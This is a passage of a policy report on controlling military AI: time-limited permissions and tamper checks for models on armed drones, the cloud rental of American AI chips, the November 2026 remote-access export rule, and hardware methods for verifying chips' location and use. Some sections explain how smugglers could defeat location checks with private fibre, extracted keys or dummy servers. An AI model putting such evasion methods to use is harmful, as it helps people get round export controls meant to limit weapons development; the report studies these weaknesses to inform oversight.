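If an onboard check finds altered software, the drone should lock its weapon at once, even if its permission has hours left. Altered software probably means that something is wrong with the drone, while an expired permission does not. The flight controller should be able to bring the drone home without the AI computer, because secure boot may prevent that computer from restarting. The onboard checks must also leave the flight software enough processor time. Spina and colleagues similarly advise that security checks on industrial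 machinery must not delay time-critical controls.

### How long a withdrawn model stays active

Suppose testers discover that the model mistakes some ambulances for military trucks, and the force withdraws it. The launch stations stop issuing permissions, but a drone that left a minute earlier can use the model for almost six more hours. In the worst case:

time in use after withdrawal = time for the news to reach the launch station + length of the permission

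If a remote station receives its list of withdrawn versions once a day and permissions last six hours, a withdrawn version could stay in use for up to 24 + 6 = 30 hours. Shortening permissions to three hours would reduce this only to 27 hours. Delivering the list every hour would reduce it to seven, so the force should first make deliveries more frequent.

Total exposure also depends on how many drones are out. The table assumes that a force launches ten an hour, that every station learns of the withdrawal at once, and that each drone uses its model until the permission ends.

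| Length of permission | Drones still permitted at withdrawal | Total hours of use remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | 20 |
| 6 hours | 60 | 180 |
| 12 hours | 120 | 720 |

On average, each drone has half its permission time left, so the total is 10 × L × L/2 hours of use, where L is the length of a permission in hours. Doubling L doubles the number of drones and quadruples the hours of use. Many flights would end early, which would reduce these totals.

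Spina and colleagues recommend that the credentials computers use to identify themselves to each other last at most two to three times the interval between checks, which means no more than three minutes if checks run every minute. Their draft allows longer lifetimes if the operator documents the added exposure and compensates with more monitoring or faster revocation. A revocation cannot reach a drone that is out of contact, which leaves only monitoring. The drone's permission should therefore cover only the planned mission and a modest reserve. A 24-hour permission for a four-hour flight would be hard to justify.

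If drones can still receive radio messages, the force can shorten the time they run a faulty model. It could broadcast a signed order to stop using the model, which drones could receive without transmitting and revealing their positions. But an enemy who jammed the broadcast would keep the faulty model running. If drones instead needed regular renewals of their permission to run the model, jamming would stop them from using it. A force could combine the two by granting permission long enough for the mission and using a stop order to end it early if needed. A broadcast renewal would provide no new evidence from the drone, so the force would still rely on the check before launch.

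### When the enemy has the drone

The Pentagon's DoDI 8500.01 requires weapons programmes to manage the risk of "battlefield loss", and its Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms, but neither prescribes a method. One approach is to have a sensor detect when someone opens the case and erase the key that decrypts the model's weights. The key may be only 32 bytes long, so the computer can erase it far faster than many gigabytes of weights. This protects the encrypted file in storage, but the running model is unencrypted in memory, so the computer must also cut the power or clear the memory.

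If a drone's TPM is on a separate chip, an attacker can attach probes to the wires between it and the processor and read a disk key as it passes. NSA advises Windows users to add a PIN, but a drone has nobody aboard to type one. A TPM built into the processor exposes far less wiring, but NSA warns that it may have a lower security certification and may leak secrets through side channels, such as timing or power use.

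The countdown offers little protection once a drone is in an enemy laboratory. Technicians can freeze the clock, or ignore it and attack the chip. Spina and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope because they expect the cloud provider to guard the machines.

The force can still limit the damage. If each drone has its own key, stealing one key does not let the enemy impersonate the others. But the drones all carry the same weights, so an enemy who extracts them from one drone has the whole fleet's model. The force might therefore put a small model trained for one task on its drones and keep its most capable models in guarded buildings.

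A drone that goes silent may be jammed, crashed or captured, and the force may not know which. Once the permission and any reserve for the flight home have run out, the networks should stop accepting the drone's identity. If it returns late, staff should inspect it and repeat the full check before reconnecting it. The NSA recommends manufacturers' certificates that record a device's hardware and firmware, which could help staff notice a replaced part.

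### Why armed forces want edge models and vendors may refuse

AI that runs in the cloud stops working when the connection drops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be used mainly where communications are unreliable. Limited bandwidth is another reason to run models locally. In FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure*, an executive at HP, which sells computers for running models locally, describes models at sea that analyse reconnaissance images on board. They can report a ship's type and position without transmitting the raw images.

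Demand for drones and autonomous systems is growing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots across the US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites estimates that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April, says the speed of future war "may require" completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If a drone were jammed, that person would have to have decided before it lost contact.

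A vendor has reasons to refuse to let its model run on a drone. The model is easier to steal there and closer to the firing of a weapon. During a flight, the vendor cannot fix a weak filter or see what the model is doing. OpenAI's requirement that its models run only in the cloud avoids all of these problems.

Time-limited keys would reassure a vendor most if the vendor issued them, because it could stop renewing them after a breach of its terms. The June memorandum makes this very difficult. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* likewise reports that vendors lose the ability to disable deployed systems. The force would therefore control the keys and could keep renewing them after the vendor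 had objected.

The vendor's last real chance to refuse is before it hands over the weights. Even then, refusing could be costly, because the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy. If the vendor refuses, a military force can still train its own small model or put an open-weight one on the drone.

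## Why may remote cloud access matter as much as the export of chips?

A force that trains its own model for a drone needs far more computing power for training than the drone will carry. It can rent processors over the internet from a cloud company instead of owning them, even if the processors are in another country.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to slow the growth of Chinese military AI. Until November 2026 it did little to stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the cloud as a largely unregulated way to access American computing power.

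Renting out chips through the cloud deserves as much attention as exporting them. A military or its contractors can train a model on rented chips, so a ban on sales does not stop them. A cloud provider can also measure, monitor and switch off the machines it keeps, while an exporter normally loses that ability on delivery.

### Training on somebody else's chips

To train a model in the cloud, a customer sends its data and training program to the data centre, runs the program on rented chips, and downloads the finished weights. Tan considers the cloud more than enough for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis. Autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical access to the chips.

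A military would hesitate to send secrets to a foreign company's data center, but pretraining, the stage of training that needs thousands of chips, involves few secrets. The model learns language and general knowledge in this stage, mostly from public text. Retraining it on classified documents takes far less computing power, and a small language model may need only a few hours on one GPU. A military could therefore rent a large cluster abroad for pretraining, bring the weights home, and do the classified work on a few chips of its own.

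A military might not have to rent the chips itself. According to Tan, the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. The procurement records that two House committees found show the PLA seeking servers to run Alibaba's Qwen model. This evidence shows how a commercial company could use rented American chips to train a model that its country's armed forces then run at home, though it does not tie any particular PLA system to a training run abroad.

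### What the keeper of the machine can do

In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls, changed how officials judge applications to export certain chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Trump administration has since allowed some Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, case by case, but not its newer Blackwell chips.

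An export licence can carry conditions, but once the buyer has the chip, the US government largely depends on the buyer to follow them. The manufacturer could withhold updates or revoke the chip's certificate, which would make the chip fail attestation but wouldn't stop it from computing.

A data-centre operator has much more control. It knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and it can cut off the power or the network in the middle of a job. Tan notes that cloud providers have the technical ability to monitor what their customers run but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy.

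Confidential computing reduces a cloud operator's ability to see what its customers are running, so the technology that protects an honest customer from the operator would also hide a military project. The operator could still count the chips and stop the job. It could also refuse to rent chips in confidential mode or require attestation of the training program first, though proofs of a chip's location or workload also have limits.

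The table compares three ways of using an American chip from abroad. In the third, the user only sends prompts to a model that somebody else runs, without renting any chips.

| | Exported chip | Rented chip | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware | The buyer | The data-centre operator | The model's provider, or the provider's cloud contractor |
| Who can attest it | The buyer, who decides whether anyone else sees the evidence | The operator for the machine, and the customer for the software it loads | The provider. Users get evidence only if the provider offers it |
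| Who can revoke access | Nobody, in practice. The supplier can only refuse further chips and updates | The operator, or a government that can put pressure on the operator | The provider, one account at a time |
| What the user can take away | The chip and everything made on it | The trained weights and other results | Answers, perhaps enough of them to train an imitation |

The operator of a rented chip decides whether to switch it off, and the operator may not be American. If US officials want to stop a training run in Jakarta, they have to persuade an Indonesian company or threaten its future supply of chips.

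A military that rents computing power risks losing access to it. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and a foreign cloud provider could shut down a rented server. A cautious military would therefore rent computing power for training, where an interruption would cause delay and expense, and use its own machines for anything it needs in wartime.

### Who is known to have rented chips?

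There is good public evidence that Chinese companies rent advanced American chips, but the evidence that the Chinese military does so is thin, and some of it shows only that an institution wanted to buy something.

#### Requests to buy

In 2024 Reuters reviewed Chinese tenders, which are public invitations to bid. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services, the figure usually quoted from that period. A tender does not show that anyone supplied the service, or what the buyer used it for. "State-linked" can describe a public university as well as a weapons laboratory. The review is now mainly of historical interest because the chips have changed a good deal in two years.

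The PLA's own procurement records are more recent and clearly military, but they too are requests. They are also for servers to run models, not rented time to train them. That suggests the PLA wants to own the machines it uses for operations, which fits a military's reasons for not depending on a cloud provider.

#### Commercial use

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, INF Tech develops AI for finance and health and was not on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

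According to PC Gamer's summary of the Journal's reporting, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. The chips stayed in Indonesia and the Chinese company used them over a network, although PC Gamer writes that they "made their way to China".

The military connection in this case is indirect. Inspur, a Chinese company, owns a third of Aivres's parent. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on military supercomputers. The ownership link is evidence about who profited from the sale of the racks, but it does not show that anyone trained a military model on them.

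The Chinese technology company Tencent made a larger deal with Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. According to a Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech, one customer signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Tan attributes all 15,000 chips to Tencent, which goes further than the Financial Times report. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, found that the arrangement broke no rule then in force.

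*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

#### Military use

None of these cases establishes that a Chinese military unit has trained a model on rented American chips. A military contractor would have good reason to hide such work behind an ordinary company, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it has not happened.

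The better-documented military cases, the PLA-linked distillation and the Russian freelance team's drone software, involve hosted models. Both groups got military value from American AI without having to obtain the chips it ran on.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies it by what large amounts of computing power can do: train and run models that help to design weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.)

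The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts China, Russia, Iran and 19 others in that group. BIS decides applications case by case.

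#### Twelve million TPP

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million, or 334 of the newer B200s, by National Law Review's calculation.

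INF Tech's reported cluster consisted of 32 racks with 72 chips each. National Law Review puts such a rack at 2,592,000 TPP, so:

32 × 2,592,000 ≈ 82.9 million TPP

Tencent's capacity is harder to estimate because "a significant portion" is vague. The table gives estimates for three possible shares, assuming that all of Datasection's chips are B200s at 36,000 TPP each.

| Customer | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
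|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,304 | 82.9 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent, with a tenth of Datasection's chips | 1,500 | 54 million | 4.5 |
| Tencent, with half | 7,500 | 270 million | 22.5 |
| Tencent, with all | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |

Some of the chips are faster than this. Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that Datasection ordered 10,000 B300s for a site in Sydney. If those are among the 15,000, the total rises to 720 million TPP, or 60 times the threshold. Tencent would fall below the threshold only if it used about 2 per cent or less of the chips.

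#### How much can a force do below the threshold?

The threshold of 12 million TPP is a lot of computing power for military purposes, although law firms describe it as low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's unenforced plan for controlling chips worldwide, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

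Suppose a cluster just under the threshold runs for 90 days at 40 per cent of its top speed. With 16-bit numbers, its top speed is 750,000 trillion operations a second:

750,000 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so the cluster could train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning run by Chantasantitam and colleagues took one GPU about four and a half hours, and the cluster could repeat it about 4,000 times a day. The rule may slow Chinese companies that want to train the largest models, but it leaves an armed force plenty of computing power to retrain a model for military use.

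Tan judges that INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune frontier models but far too few to train new ones. That may be true of the most advanced models, but many military tasks do not need a frontier model. By the same arithmetic, INF Tech's cluster could train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 38 trillion tokens in 90 days.

#### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Datasection's sites in Japan and Australia may count as linked, depending on how the company runs them.

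The threshold applies to the combined total for all the covered companies a data centre serves. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups that each rented 76 H100s in the same building would push the data centre over the limit, although none of them could train a very large model alone. But one customer that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators could stay under the limit everywhere. It would struggle to train a single large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could easily run separate fine-tuning jobs.

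#### Customer checks

The rule relies on chip sellers to find out who is renting. A seller must obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that sellers who do not need a licence must still warn recipients about the restriction.

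According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Tencent's use of a third party would therefore not exempt its deal. The rule might also cover a hosted model that runs in a foreign data centre and serves enough Chinese companies.

These checks cover who owns the customer but not what the customer is training, with one exception. A data centre needs no licence for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The same chips could also train a language model overnight, so someone would have to verify that they were not used that way.

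#### Chips already installed

The rule also applies to hardware that left the United States before November. If a data centre starts providing covered companies with more than 12 million TPP, it needs a licence for the new use, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity on contracts of five to seven years, so some operators may have to choose between their present customers and their next shipment of chips. WilmerHale complains that BIS does not define the "significant" computing power that triggers this duty, though BIS presumably means the 12 million threshold.

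The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An Indonesian company like Indosat would now need a licence for a new cluster even if it had no Chinese customers.

The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Jakarta could try to rent one in Texas. Tan, who wrote before the rule existed, expected that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards those in the United States.

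### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to tell cloud companies that its regulations did not cover them. In guidance quoted by WilmerHale, it said that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing powers were insufficient.

That bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would let the Commerce Department control remote access in the same way as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, where the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate has not passed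 it.

A company that challenged the November rule in court could quote the bill's supporters. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Republican sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, agreed that the law did not explicitly cover remote access.

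BIS has a reasonable case for its authority over new shipments. It has long had power over chip exports, and section 744.24 makes the export depend on how the buyer will use the chips. Tan also thought that BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by putting conditions on chip exports. The case is weaker for an operator that already has the chips and only signs a new customer. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer", although the chips don't move. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

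BIS has also reinterpreted section 744.23, a 2023 provision that requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says the provision always covered cases in which a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the provision to report themselves. Tan and the OECD had both described such rentals as lawful. If INF Tech used more than half of the Indonesian data centre's capacity, BIS could argue that the original export needed a licence. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable, and a court might well ask why BIS had told the industry otherwise.

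The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this for future cases. It would also allow BIS to regulate rentals inside the United States, but BIS would have to write rules before the Act forbade any rental. Those rules could be very broad, because the definition covers any foreign person. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of the bill, described it to the House as aimed at people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition does not name those countries.

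Congress may restrict remote access through the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips to it. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Congress still had to pass the combined bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

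### Arguments against cloud controls

Bill Huizenga, another supporter of the bill, told the House that China shouldn't be able to rent a chip it can't buy. Opponents mostly concede that renting gives China computing power, but argue that stopping it would harm the United States more than allowing it.

The rule could deprive the US of intelligence, because a Chinese company that trains in an American cloud may reveal what it is working on. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can judge how much this yields. The argument is weaker for the data centres that the rule mainly affects, because Indosat and Datasection are not US providers. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect more at home.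 If the rule pushed some of these companies into American data centres, US intelligence agencies might learn more than before, as long as they were monitoring them.

Tan describes cloud controls as leverage that Washington can use only once. By using it early, the United States gives up a threat it might need more in a later crisis, and invites retaliation. When the United States widened its export controls in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, and American weapons depend on them. But leaving cloud access unrestricted also weakens American bargaining power, because a permit to buy chips is worth less to a company that can already rent better ones.

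Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, suggests that the new proposals could push buyers towards Chinese chips. It compares the proposals to a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

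The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence about cloud controls. Those sales were made before the November rule and inside China, where American controls already limited what buyers could get and Beijing was telling companies to use domestic chips. The greater danger is in Southeast Asia, where an operator that finds American customer checks too troublesome could buy Chinese hardware instead. Tan reports that China currently has a severe shortage of AI chips to export, so such a switch may be some years away.

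Customer checks are weak. A renter can set up a shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network, or spread its work among several providers. Tan cites US government auditors who found that checking hardware exports already stretched BIS. Most of the checking will therefore fall to data centres, which lose income whenever they turn a customer away. The rule gives them a reason to check properly, because they need more chips. That incentive is weaker for an operator that has all the chips it wants or plans to close after a single profitable contract.

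This is probably the most serious objection for military purposes, because a small contractor could retrain a model for a weapon on a few dozen rented chips. That is far below the rule's threshold, so no seller would have to ask about it. A large commercial company such as Tencent would need tens of thousands of rented chips, which would be hard to hide.

### Where renting and owning differ

An operator can switch off rented chips, but it cannot disable a model that a customer has already trained on them and downloaded. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 397 billion parameters is about 794 gigabytes, which the customer could download in under two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Cancelling the contract after that would stop further training on the operator's machines but would not affect the copy.

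The November rule does nothing about the copy either. BIS had never enforced its control on exporting certain model weights, and it removed that control when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. An operator could keep the weights by allowing decryption only inside its own attested servers and blocking downloads, but a customer training its own model would be very unlikely to accept those terms. The operator's control is therefore most useful before and during the training run.

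Owning chips matters more for using a model than for training it, because a jammed drone or a headquarters whose cables are cut cannot rely on a distant data centre. The chips for such systems have to enter the country, so export controls can still slow a force that has trained an excellent model abroad. The controls have less effect if the model is small, because compression lets it run on cheaper hardware that is easier to obtain or to make at home.

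Owned chips are also more reliable than rented ones in a crisis. If China and the United States came close to war, Washington could press operators in Japan or Indonesia to drop their Chinese customers within hours, but the H200s that Nvidia has already sold to China would keep running.

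## Could rented and exported chips prove where they are and what they are used for?

The November rule on remote access relies on data centre operators to check their customers, but confidential computing limits what operators can check. An operator can look up who owns a customer without reading the customer's files. However, to tell whether a customer qualifies for the rule's exemption for recommendation systems, the operator has to know what the chips are computing. If the customer rents the chips in confidential mode, the operator sees little more than electricity use and encrypted traffic.

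### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

One proposed solution is for the TEE to sign a single statement about the job and reveal nothing else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three examples: that the total computation stayed below a threshold, that the customer did not train on a prohibited dataset, and that a particular safety test produced a particular result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes private reports of how much computing power and which chips a training run used.

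Suppose a customer wants to run a finished model (inference), and the operator wants to be sure the customer isn't training a new one. They could agree on a published program that answers prompts and has no function for changing weights. The TEE would measure this program, then load the customer's encrypted weights as a secret input. The operator could check the program's hash to confirm that the server was doing only inference, without learning which model it ran or what anyone asked it.

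To prove that training stayed below a limit, the agreed program would have to count operations as it trained. At the end the TEE could sign:

Sign(hash of program ‖ "total below 10²³ operations" ‖ dates ‖ nonce)

Both methods require the customer to run an agreed program. But many AI developers write their own training code and change it often, and a TEE that accepts any code can prove very little about what the code does. A customer with an inference-only server could also save the model's answers and train another model on them elsewhere. The signed total covers only the machines that report to it, so a customer of three cloud companies could stay under the limit at each while exceeding it overall.

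Ansari judges that this use of TEEs still needs research and development, partly because protected GPUs could not yet work together. NVIDIA's B200 servers can now protect eight GPUs at once, which is enough for smaller jobs, but frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Physical attacks on the memory are less of a worry with rented chips than with exported ones, because the customer cannot touch the machine. They would still matter if the operator helped a customer cheat to keep a large contract.

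### Measuring distance by signal delay

An exporter may want to check whether a chip it sold is in the right country. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location can send the chip a challenge and time the reply, in which the chip proves its identity with its own secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that whatever holds the key is nearby. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

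Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond through air and about 200 km through glass fibre. The measured time includes the journey in both directions, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

For example, a landmark in Singapore could check a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Could the chip be on Hainan? |
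|---|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 16 milliseconds | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre, such as radio |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because even a chip right next to the landmark could take 30 milliseconds to answer if its traffic took an indirect route. Using several landmarks can narrow the possible area, since each can rule out different places. If an owner deliberately delays the replies, the possible area grows, which may itself be a reason to send an inspector.

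Ordinary attestation is far too slow for locating a chip by timing its replies. In tests by Schambach and colleagues, attesting a processor and GPU took 1.16 seconds, and a reply that slow would show only that the chip was within 116,000 km. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a firmware update that would give each chip a secret key and a small interface just for answering landmarks. They estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

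Chip location verification is close to ready. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that researchers had demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that getting it ready would take two to four years, but Avellar and Grunewald now think it would take about one.

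#### How to fake a location

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is. This works if the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of ordinary internet traffic. Suppose the verifier assumes 100 km per millisecond because public routes are indirect. It would conclude from a 20-millisecond round trip that the chip was within 1,000 km, but a chip farther away on Hainan could reply that fast over a straight private cable. The verifier can prevent this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light, but each chip could then be anywhere in a larger area, even when nobody is cheating.

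Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that a smuggler with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. The smuggler could then ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the landmark with that key. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs, but only in small tests. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify the timings without the key.

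A chip cannot reply to a remote check while it is in a shipping crate or on an air-gapped network. A missing reply might therefore mean that the chip is in a warehouse, has broken down or is in a foreign military data centre, and somebody would have to visit to find out which.

Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced machines already shipped to China with dummy servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection.

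Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors switch the equipment on. Officials could also pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy. Data centres already replace failed GPUs, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found signal-delay checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommends combining those checks with a few visits.

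### Counting the computation

From its rental records, a cloud operator can already calculate the most computation a customer could have done. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For 100 of them running for a day, the limit is:

100 × 989 trillion × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹ operations

The real total will be lower because chips spend time waiting for data. Ansari rates billing records as usable now, though each provider can count only its own machines.

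The owner of an exported chip isn't billed by the hour, so the chip itself would have to record how much it is used. H100s already have counters for operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner who altered the firmware might be able to change the figures. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, has proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these circuits would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Another proposal would put the meter in a sealed guarantee processor beside the chip.

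Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use. Engineers would also have to prevent double counting when several chips share a job.

Even an accurate meter would probably miss a small military project. Chantasantitam and colleagues' fine-tuning run took about four and a half hours on one H100, so it could have used at most 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The EU's threshold for a general-purpose model with systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, more than 600,000 times as much. A threshold low enough to detect the smaller job would also flag almost every customer.

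### Identifying a job from outside

A large training run tends to draw steady power and move a lot of data between chips. Software can use these signals to guess what a customer is doing without reading their program. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using power consumption, network traffic, and how busy the processor cores and memory were.

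That accuracy could still produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the training runs and 95 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The operator could ask the flagged customers for an explanation, but it couldn't reasonably cut them all off.

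Ansari considers workload classification ready for use where customers cooperate. Researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training across several providers. Power readings alone are weaker evidence of what chips are used for, because a climate simulation could draw as much power as training the language model BLOOM did, a steady load of about 150 kilowatts.

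Confidential computing also makes workloads harder to classify, because reducing the power and timing leaks that threaten trusted execution environments (TEEs) may leave the operator with fewer signals to analyze.

### Licences that expire

A chip could be designed to run at full speed only with a current licence. In the design Ansari describes, each licence grants an allowance of computation, which the chip counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down, in one version to 1 per cent of normal performance. Each licence request includes a nonce, a number used only once, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. In principle, an owner could carry the licence into an air-gapped site on a memory stick.

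Of the mechanisms proposed for exported chips, this one would give a supplier most of the control that a cloud operator has. For that reason, a foreign military would be very unlikely to buy such chips for anything important. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared outside interference, and a licence that Washington could decline to renew would expose other governments to a real risk of it.

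Chip makers have not built such licensing securely enough to resist a state. An owner might attack the circuits that check the licence, and anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license any chip that accepts it. If the issuer's service failed, honest owners could lose the use of their computers. Ansari rates the technology as needing research and considers remote disablement politically speculative.

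### Limits on linking chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. A manufacturer could let each chip communicate at full speed only with an approved group and restrict its other connections. One proposal limits those other connections to 1 gigabyte a second. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips. This could help enforce a limit on a cluster's size and verify which chips belong to it.

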